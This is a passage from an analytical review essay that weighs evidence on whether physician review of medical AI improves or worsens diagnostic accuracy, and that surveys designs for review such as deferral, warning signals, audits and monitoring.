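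They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving quickly and reliance on it erodes physicians' skills. They cite research in medicine and other fields to argue that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI together. They conclude that having a doctor correct the AI, whether in the loop or on the loop, is likely to make care worse.

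Emanuel put the argument in terms of w in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*. If AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors, and a correction becomes more likely to be a mistake as the AI improves. The last row of the first table shows the same effect. A likely reason for these mistakes is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and overrule an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the essay reports that about three-quarters of studies of this tendency found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

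Emanuel and colleagues also point to chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but for some years people playing with computers could still beat computers alone. By 2017, even the best human-AI teams could not. Chess differs from medicine, however, because the program has complete information about the position and the result shows who played better. A medical AI has only what somebody has recorded about the patient, and a doctor may never find out whether a diagnosis was right.

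The essay excludes surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures from its argument, and predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" cognitive workflows by 2030. Epocrates quotes its conclusion that better care from AI alone is "unsettling but seems probable".

Three of the four authors have financial interests in the subject. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist with investments in OpenAI and other AI companies. He has also invested in Curai Health, an online primary care company whose chief executive is his son and co-author, Neal Khosla. Emanuel is a bioethicist and a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a scathing reply to the essay. The fourth, Baker-Butler, is a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania. These interests are a good reason to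 check how the authors chose and interpreted their evidence, but they do not make the argument wrong. The physician Vinay Prasad reports that the essay angered many colleagues, but he considers its central claim entirely possible.

### What experiments on human-AI teams found

The essay's main evidence about teams is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared each team with whichever of its members did better alone, and expressed the difference in standard deviations to combine results from different tasks.

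On average, teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people alone were better than AI, adding the AI improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When AI alone was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In another on identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%.

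This supports Emanuel and colleagues, but their application of it to medicine requires some caution. Only about 20 of the 106 experiments were medical, and all date from before mid-2023, so few involved LLMs like those in use now. The average also does not show that adding a person always worsens the results of an AI that outperforms that person. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, human-AI combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions, so a doctor who edits an AI's draft letter may add more than one who reviews its diagnosis.

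People can also improve at working with an AI if they find out when it was wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) revisits the studies in the meta-analysis and argues that most gave participants little chance to learn. Teams tended to do better in experiments where participants saw the correct answer after each decision. A doctor reviewing an AI often gets no such feedback, or gets it months later, so the poorer results from experiments without feedback may be closer to ordinary practice.

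Two reviews cover medicine directly. In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which the essay also cites, teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone, according to Medical Economics. This result is weaker than the essay's claim, because a check that adds nothing wastes time but does not harm patients. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, likewise found that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently beat the LLM alone, though they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. Clinicians with an LLM produced better documentation, but factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%.

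Three of the studies described earlier reported enough detail to estimate c and w. The table treats the clinicians' final answers as if they were a review of the AI's answers.

| | AI's error rate (e) | AI's errors corrected (c) | AI's right answers spoiled (w) | Error rate of clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleeds (Khoruzhaya and colleagues) | 9.9% | About 99% | At most 0.5% | 0.5% |
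| Skin disease questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 17.4% |
| Lung pathology (Guo and colleagues) | 2.3% | 22% | 7% | 8.3% |

The Moscow radiologists made far fewer errors than the AI, mainly because they dismissed nearly all of its 292 false alarms. In the other two studies, the AI alone would have made fewer errors than the clinicians who used it. Those clinicians were still much more accurate than clinicians working without AI, so a hospital that compared only these two groups would have missed that the AI did better alone. This pattern matches the meta-analysis, as does the Leipzig fracture study, in which the AI and the residents were about equally accurate alone and the residents did better with AI.

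The estimates of w are probably higher than they would be if doctors only had to approve or reject an AI's decisions. In the skin disease study, physicians gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where the AI was right. In 61 of these, they had already been wrong before they saw the AI's answer and did not adopt it. In the other 6, they abandoned a right answer. Under an approval rule, the AI's answer stands unless the doctor changes it, so an unsure doctor might let more right answers through, and more wrong ones as well. The order in which the doctor and the AI give their opinions could also affect both quantities.

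UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, from a diagnostic safety centre at the University of California, San Francisco, describes research in which combining a clinician's diagnoses with an LLM's gave more accurate results than either alone. Even groups of medical students and LLMs outperformed individual clinicians and groups of clinicians. This method merges separate opinions, so doctors can't copy the AI's errors or overrule its correct answers. The results are good evidence that doctors know things that LLMs miss, but they don't show whether doctors can use that knowledge when reviewing an AI's answer. Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2025, reporting that physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. The number of cases and the clinicians' experience limit that result, according to the summary *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*.

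### MAI-DxO and other contests between AI and doctors

Most of the essay's evidence that AI outperforms physicians comes from comparisons in which each works separately. In one study of 159 simulated consultations, physicians gave Google's AMIE system favourable ratings 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaints, compared with 50% for doctors. In another, OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset.

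The largest recent contest between AI and doctors appeared in *Science* in October 2026, two months after the essay. Microsoft tested its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) and announced the results in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also reports them. The AI and the doctors started with only part of the case and had to ask for information, order tests and revise their ideas before settling on a diagnosis.

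| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% | Not given |

The second row, which covers the emergency cases, matters more for everyday medicine. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes cases partly because they are unusual, and a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. The AI's lead on the emergency cases was smaller, but still 33 percentage points. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, so the lead over a well-staffed hospital could be even smaller.

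The study did not test whether a doctor would improve MAI-DxO's decisions. Its 17% error rate leaves many answers to correct, so by the formula, a reviewer who changed 2% of the right answers to wrong ones would need to correct only about 10% of the wrong answers to make review worthwhile. A reviewer who spoiled 7%, as in the lung pathology trial, would need to correct about 34%. Doctors who solved 36% of the hard cases by themselves may struggle to recognise the AI's errors on those cases, but their score is not enough to calculate c, the share of the AI's errors they would correct, because c depends on whether they solved the same cases as the AI.

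Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently, which will show how accurate the AI is with real patients. To measure whether physician review improves the AI's decisions, the study would also need physicians who see the AI's assessment and can change it.

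Brodeur and colleagues have already tested an LLM, an OpenAI reasoning model, on real records of emergency patients from that hospital. In one case described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the model correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, explained the illness. According to allenlimd's critique, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the model was right in 67% of cases when patients arrived, compared with 50% to 55% for two senior physicians. The difference was no longer statistically significant by the time the hospital admitted the patients and had more test results. The AI's advantage may therefore be greatest when little information is available.

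That experiment tested second opinions on written records, and neither the model nor the physicians had to manage a patient as the illness developed. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* quotes Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, who objected to a press release that described the model as outperforming doctors in emergency room decisions.

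LLMs are also better at some of the essay's five tasks than at others. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Rao and colleagues in which current LLMs were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the possible diagnoses beforehand. A doctor's review might be more useful at that earlier stage, when leaving a diagnosis off the list could mean that nobody orders the right test.

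### Replies about accuracy

The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies behind it did not take place in real medical practice, Southwick reports. Emanuel accepts that few did, and blames this partly on the lack of rules for liability and payment. One exception is a 2023 randomised trial of a voice-based AI that adjusted insulin doses. Patients who used it reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But setting the dose of one drug is a much narrower task than diagnosing a new patient, and reaching a dose faster is not itself a health outcome. Real-world evidence for human review is also scarce, because most experiments on human-AI teams used written cases or old images.

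A further objection to what the studies measured is that doing better on a measurable step, such as following a guideline, does not always improve patients' health. The physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, points out that decades of work on healthcare quality have shown this. Ranji's example is the randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya, where clinicians with AI wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

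The general point is sound, but the Kenyan trial is weak evidence against autonomous AI. It tested clinicians working with AI, and the clinicians made the decisions and often did not follow the AI's advice. Emanuel could cite the trial as an example of people reducing the benefit of good advice.

A person at the bedside has information the AI lacks. The model in the *Science* study of emergency records did not process images, sounds or nonverbal cues, according to TechSpot. In Nairobi, the AI flagged a baby's fast heart rate, but the clinical officer heard the abnormal heart sound through her stethoscope. The AI could not have inferred that sound from the written record. A reviewer who reads the same text as the AI can therefore catch only errors of reasoning or attention, while one who examines the patient can also catch errors that come from missing facts.

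This is a stronger argument for having a person examine the patient than for having a person approve the diagnosis. A nurse could listen to the heart, record the abnormal sound and leave the rest to the AI. The doctor's approval adds something only if she notices facts that nobody recorded or recognises that a recorded fact is wrong. That may happen often with frail or confused patients and rarely with a routine test result, so the case for review could differ between patients in the same clinic.

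### Replies about responsibility and patients' wishes

Other replies would matter even if AI were more accurate. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said physicians have to be in the loop because medicine is the delivery of care to people. He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. That is a claim about what patients want, and some might change their minds if they knew the LLM made fewer mistakes. Others might accept a slightly higher risk of error in return for care from a person. Ranji also says that quality measures often leave out trust and communication.

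The association's August 2026 framework, written with the Digital Medicine Society, makes physicians responsible for weighing competing risks and for making decisions that fit each patient's circumstances and goals. Some of these decisions have no answer that is correct for everyone, so a more accurate AI could not settle them. For example, one patient with cancer may want the treatment that offers the longest life, while another would rather avoid its side effects. An AI might help patients work out what they want, but a patient may still want a person to explain the choice and take responsibility for it afterwards.

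A physician could be responsible for a service she supervises as a whole without approving each decision. Her approval also does not settle who should be at fault when she accepts an error she could not reasonably have caught. These replies may justify keeping a doctor involved even where her review adds errors, but a hospital that relies on them should know how many. Emanuel concedes that the public forgives deaths caused by people more readily than deaths caused by machines. That affects whether patients will accept autonomous AI, but not which arrangement causes fewer deaths.

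### How deskilling weakens the check

A reviewer corrects an AI's errors by using skills that she learned without it. If she practises those skills less, she may correct a smaller share of its errors. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and she wrongly changes 2% of its correct decisions, her review reduces the total number of errors only if she corrects more than 18% of the AI's errors.

| Share of AI errors corrected (c) | Final rate if the AI's error rate is 10% | Final rate if the AI's error rate is 5% |
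|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| 30% | 8.8% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 6.4% |

If the AI improves while her skills decline, the check can become harmful sooner. With the better AI, she has to correct more than 38% of its errors for her review to help, so it would become harmful if the share she corrects, c, fell from 50% to 30%. A hospital that tested the arrangement when it installed the software would not notice this unless it repeated the test.

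The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to detect polyps at the end of 2021. Endoscopists then used AI for some colonoscopies and not for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

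| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Those in which the endoscopist found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative drop of about a fifth. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the fall.

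The study was observational and had no comparison centres that continued without AI, so something else that changed over the same months could have caused the decline. Workload may have risen, since the study includes 795 colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from after (with and without AI). If each endoscopist was busier, haste or fatigue could have lowered detection. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. Three months is too short to show whether the decline would continue, or whether endoscopists would recover after a period without AI.

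Even if AI caused the whole decline, the study measured c only indirectly. It counted the patients in whom endoscopists found adenomas without AI, whereas c is the share of the AI's misses that they catch while using it. If c fell by the same fifth, from 50% to about 39%, review would still reduce a 10% error rate to 7.9%, but it would lower a 5% rate only to 4.9%. The Polish result is therefore a serious warning about endoscopists' unaided skill, but it does not show that human review has already become useless.

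A stronger study would first measure endoscopists' unaided detection, then introduce AI at randomly chosen centres and keep testing every endoscopist without it. The Danish hospitals followed part of this design by alternating between two weeks with AI and two weeks without, but the published comparison did not track the same endoscopists' unaided detection from before they first used AI.

Clinicians can also learn from an AI. At Penda Health in Kenya, clinicians who could see AI Consult's alerts began to avoid problems before the tool pointed them out. This result may differ from the one in Poland because AI Consult comments on what a clinician has already written, while a polyp marker does part of the searching. Neither study tested this explanation.

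Doctors' unaided skill also matters when AI is unavailable. Emanuel told Southwick that health systems will still need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* suggests that doctors who rely too heavily on AI may lose skills and be helpless during such an outage. This is an opinion, not a measured effect, but it gives hospitals a reason to preserve doctors' skills even for tasks where their review no longer improves the AI's decisions.

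## Ways to make human review of AI more reliable

Hospitals can influence how many of an AI's errors clinicians correct, and how many new ones they introduce, by changing what clinicians see, when they see it and which cases they review. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on written cases and old images, and some reduced one kind of error while increasing another.

### Who gives the first opinion

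A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may never form a view of her own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order matters. They gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to compare its analysis with theirs, list the disagreements and criticise each diagnosis.

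One group of 27 read the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references. They then entered their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised their answers. Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
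| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial therefore does not support the idea that physicians do better if they think before seeing the AI's advice. However, the advice was usually good, which favours physicians who follow it early, and the researchers did not plant errors to test which order is safer when the advice is wrong.

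The physician's answer also seems to have influenced the AI's second opinion, even though the AI was instructed to disregard it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and showing the result only after the physician has answered.

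With the AI as a second opinion, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so a second look may explain part of the gain. In an earlier study with the same cases, an unmodified GPT-4 had not significantly improved physicians' scores. The structured comparison may explain the different results, but the physicians in the newer trial also had more experience with AI.

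In an experiment that planted errors in the AI's advice, radiologists had little protection whether they saw the advice before or after making their own reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that wrong advice misled them in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it first. When they saw it second, they changed a correct first reading to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The figures count slightly different mistakes, but they are too close to justify recommending one order as a safeguard.

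Recording the clinician's opinion before she sees the AI's still lets the hospital count how often she then corrects an error or abandons a right answer, as researchers did with fracture X-rays in Leipzig. But she has to do the whole task herself every time, so the AI saves her no work.

### Warning lights from several models

Another approach is to tell clinicians which AI advice to be suspicious of. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained to use LLMs. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation.

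According to the trial registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green at 100%. The table illustrates this with invented ratings and a test accuracy of 85%.

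| Confidence of the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90%, 60% | 82% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 60% | 87% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because 20 hours of training had not been enough to protect physicians in the team's earlier trial. But the same group received both the accuracy figure and the light, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The 7.6-point difference also covers all six cases, so it combines any change in how physicians handled wrong advice with any change in how they used correct advice.

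The light may work less well on errors that LLMs make by themselves. In the trial, the researchers introduced the errors, and GPT-5.1 both generated the advice and served as one of the three raters. It may detect the researchers' errors more easily than its own.

Several models can also make the same error, just as an AI and a radiologist can both miss a problem on the same scan. If two models each overlook 20 of 100 wrong recommendations, both will approve about 4 of them if their failures are unrelated, but as many as 20 if they fail on the same ones. Models can share failures when they learned from the same texts, rely on the same outdated guideline or read a patient record that lacks the decisive fact.

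*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind of checking in a pediatric decision-support tool. The LLMs that graded the tool's answers agreed with one another more than with physicians, and passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians rated unsafe. In other research, LLMs were good at spotting added or altered facts in clinical notes but could hardly distinguish a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. A passing grade from an LLM is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing, and omissions made up most of the severe errors when Wu and colleagues tested LLMs' medical advice.

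Letting the models discuss the case first does not solve the problem. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that pressure to reach a consensus can suppress a correct minority opinion. Averaging can also hide one. In the table's second row, one model's rating indicates serious doubt, but the light is only orange. Displaying the lowest rating next to the average would preserve that information, but it would also produce more false warnings and increase the risk of alert fatigue.

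### Withholding doubtful predictions

A stronger measure is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. In selective prediction, the AI gives an answer only when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise the clinician decides without it. Developers have mostly evaluated this with simulations, which assume that clinicians who get no prediction decide as they would if the AI did not exist.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, drawn from a pool of 45 real patients. Patients could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and each disease calls for a different drug. Clinicians treated the first three cases without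 AI. In the other six, one group saw a prediction for every disease. For the other group, the software replaced doubtful predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong one, along with a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. The table gives the clinicians' treatment decisions for the diseases that had a doubtful prediction.

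| | No AI | Doubtful predictions shown | Doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the disease | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left untreated despite having the disease | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed the unnecessary treatment that wrong advice had caused, but clinicians still failed to treat 42 of every 100 diseases that needed treatment, compared with 31 without AI. Leaving disease untreated may be the worse error in respiratory failure, since delaying antibiotics can do more harm than giving an unneeded dose.

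Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have thought more readily of the diseases that did have a prediction. If so, hiding all three predictions whenever one is doubtful could be safer, but the experiment did not test this. The effect on untreated disease was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, although the experienced group also differed in age and profession.

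The 55% is a favourable estimate in one respect, because a real system would not have the true diagnosis and some wrong predictions would stay on the screen. On the other hand, the cases without AI always came first, and clinicians may have been less careful by the end of the survey.

### Sending each case to the AI or to a clinician

Under selective prediction, a clinician still decides every case. Deferral can go further by letting the AI decide the cases it handles well and passing the rest to a clinician, who reads them without its help. The difficulty is to know in advance who is more likely to be right. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, presented an influential method called CoDoC, which learns this from past cases:

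1. An existing diagnostic AI gives each past scan a confidence score. Its developers do not have to change it or reveal how it works.
2. For each scan, researchers collect the score, the clinicians' decision and the true result, such as a biopsy.
3. A second, much simpler model estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score. It smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores, because few scans show disease.
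4. The second model identifies the range of scores in which clinicians do better.
5. When a new scan has a score in that range, clinicians read it in the usual way. Otherwise, the AI's result stands.

"Better" depends on how much a missed disease matters compared with a false alarm. CoDoC's developers choose a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the system defers in a range of scores if

λ × gain in sensitivity + (1 − λ) × gain in specificity > 0

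Suppose the past cases include 100 women with cancer and 9,900 without. In one range of scores, the AI called every scan normal, but 10 of the women had cancer. Clinicians found 6 of those cancers and wrongly recalled 30 healthy women. Deferring to clinicians in this range would raise overall sensitivity by 6 percentage points and lower specificity by about 0.3 points, so it is worthwhile unless specificity gets more than about 20 times the weight of sensitivity.

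Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms of 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer within 39 months. This version of CoDoC passed doubtful scans to the normal process of two readers and arbitration.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
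| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

At the setting that reduced false alarms, CoDoC outperformed the AI and was at least as good as the readers on both measures, while reducing the readers' workload by about two-thirds. But these results come from readings that clinicians made before CoDoC existed. The clinicians did not know that an AI had flagged a scan as difficult, and they were not reading difficult scans all day. The experiment on respiratory failure suggests that clinicians may decide differently when they know the AI has referred a case to them.

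CoDoC also depends on the AI's confidence score. In a test on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, it reduced false alarms for three of five commercial tuberculosis products. For the other two, no rule based on the score could have significantly improved the results. When an AI is confidently wrong, for example because it learned a shortcut such as relying on a chest tube, the case never goes to the clinician.

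Later researchers have applied the idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) reports that a similar system for liver scarring reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. Deferral is worthwhile when radiologists and AI have different strengths, and in this study the radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis while the AI was better at recognising early scarring.

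Deferral does not always improve accuracy. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested it on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI. The usual form of deferral, which assigns each case to either the AI or a radiologist, was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the system could also give a radiologist the case together with the AI's output. A rule that considered only the disease in question did as well as more complicated ones. However, the study merged the answers of up to ten radiologists into one, so a single radiologist on duty might be less accurate.

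In a separate experiment with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found it best to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI, because radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew. The two studies differ on how often AI assistance is worthwhile, but both are evidence against showing the AI's output to every radiologist for every scan.

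Most deferral systems also assume that a clinician is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks a clinician's recent accuracy and gives her fewer cases when it drops. It outperformed ordinary deferral, but the clinicians in the test were simulated. The system also needs prompt feedback on whether she was right, which is possible when a specialist rereads a fracture image the next day but hardly when a cancer appears two years later.

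If deferral works as intended, clinicians receive only the hard cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) argues that this would exhaust them and erode the skill they gain from seeing ordinary ones. The argument is plausible but isn't based on measurements. A hospital could guard against the loss of skill by also sending them some routine cases, though this would use up part of the time saved.

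### Keeping the interview separate from the advice

An AI that talks to patients needs a different kind of check, because a wrong answer can reach the patient at once. At the telehealth company Alan, a doctor rates every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, so a doctor must always be available. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested letting the doctor review the case later. Guardrailed AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE system, interviews the patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI component checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain personal medical advice.

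After the interview, the system writes a note with the patient's account, the findings, possible diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A supervising physician sees both beside the full transcript. She can edit everything except the transcript, and then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested this in 60 simulated consultations with actors as patients. Early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants also conducted the interviews under the same restrictions. The AI covered 64% of the warning signs on a checklist, compared with 40% for the physicians and 52% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The AI avoided personal advice in 90% of consultations, and the raters classed none of the exceptions as definite advice. Supervision took about 40% less physician time than a full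 text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

The physicians' edits did not significantly change the overall quality of care. Independent doctors judged that the edits improved the AI's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 cases and worsened them in 13. The physicians corrected details that the AI had made up and often added urgent steps, but the review was tiring, partly because the AI's notes were long. The physicians also saw the AI's diagnosis before forming their own, so separating the interview from the advice did nothing to prevent automation bias.

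These results don't mean that the physician is unnecessary. She and the independent doctors may have had different ideas of a good note, and she could not question the patient, which is how doctors normally find facts that the AI failed to ask about. The clinicians in the comparison groups also worked under unfamiliar restrictions, so the study probably understates how well they take histories. The study shows that an AI can mostly keep to a limited task and leave the advice to a physician, but it is much weaker evidence that she will improve the AI's proposal by reading it.

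### Checks over many cases

All the designs so far work on one patient at a time, so they cannot reveal faults that appear only across many patients, such as a higher rate of missed cancers in one group of women. They also do not prompt a reviewer to look again when she and the AI have overlooked the same thing. Finding either kind of error requires a collection of cases and a separate way to establish the right answers.

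**Random audits.** Hospitals tend to investigate complaints and disagreements, so they can miss errors that the clinician and the AI share, including those caused by automation bias. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing random samples of cases that nobody flagged and of cases where the clinician and the AI agreed. The auditors should not see the AI's verdict, because it could mislead them as it did the first reviewer. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* describes a trial of an AI that answers heart patients' questions, in which two experts check a random 20% of its answers every week.

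An audit of unflagged cases needs a sample large enough to find rare errors. If 1% of unflagged cases contain a serious error, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n cases is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This chance is 63% for 100 cases and 95% for 300, so finding no serious errors in 100 cases is weak evidence of safety.

Experts do not always agree on what counts as an error. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists using the same guidelines often disagreed about which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. An LLM auditor saves experts time, but its judgments also need checking. In a test of three commercial AI scribes, changing only the LLM's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9% to 79%. A high overall agreement rate can also hide missed errors. If clinicians judge 5 of 100 notes unsafe and the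 LLM passes all 100, it agrees with them on 95% of the notes but misses every unsafe one.

A hospital can regularly run the AI on a fixed set of cases with established answers. Because the cases stay the same, a change in the results suggests that the software has changed, and a supplier may update it without changing the product's name. The test cannot detect a change in the hospital's patients, and it becomes less useful if developers start adjusting the software to do well on it. The hospital could also test its reviewers by occasionally giving them cases in which the AI's answer is known to be wrong.

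*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, recommends a weekly or monthly review of alert rates, clusters of overrides, near-miss reports and the time staff spend on the AI's output, with an extra review after any incident or software update. If overrides cluster in one department, the AI may be unsuited to the patients there, or a team there may distrust it without good reason.

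A low override rate, like an AI draft that a doctor signs unchanged, can mean either that the AI was right or that the reviewer missed its errors. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework in which one AI component checks another, treats a rejection rate near zero as a reason for immediate review. The same rule would make sense for human reviewers. Measuring the share of AI errors that reviewers correct also requires an audit of the cases they accepted, because the override rate does not include the errors they missed.

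**Performance tracking.** After deployment, a hospital can compare the AI's output with what later happened to patients. One common tool is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small excesses that would look like chance in any single week. If a hospital normally finds 5 errors a week, it might use the rule

New total = previous total + this week's errors − 6, or zero if the result is negative

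If an update raises the average to 7 errors, the total climbs by about 1 a week and reaches an alarm limit of 5 after roughly five weeks. A lower limit would give an earlier warning but more false alarms. The hospital should apply the same method to separate groups of patients. It should track their health as well as the AI's accuracy, because a self-fulfilling prediction can look accurate.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides monitoring between developers, who track changes in the software's performance, and the organisations that use it, which check its effects on clinical work. Neither can monitor the software fully if the data are kept separately. These checks also come too late to help the patients whose cases reveal a fault, so they supplement the review of urgent individual decisions but cannot replace it.

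### Choosing a design for each failure

A hospital can combine these designs, but it first needs to know which failure it is trying to prevent.

| Failure | Design that addresses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician never forms her own view | She records an opinion before seeing the AI's | Wrong advice can still change her mind, and she saves no time |
| Wrong advice looks as convincing as right advice | Warning light from several models | Models can share errors, especially omissions |
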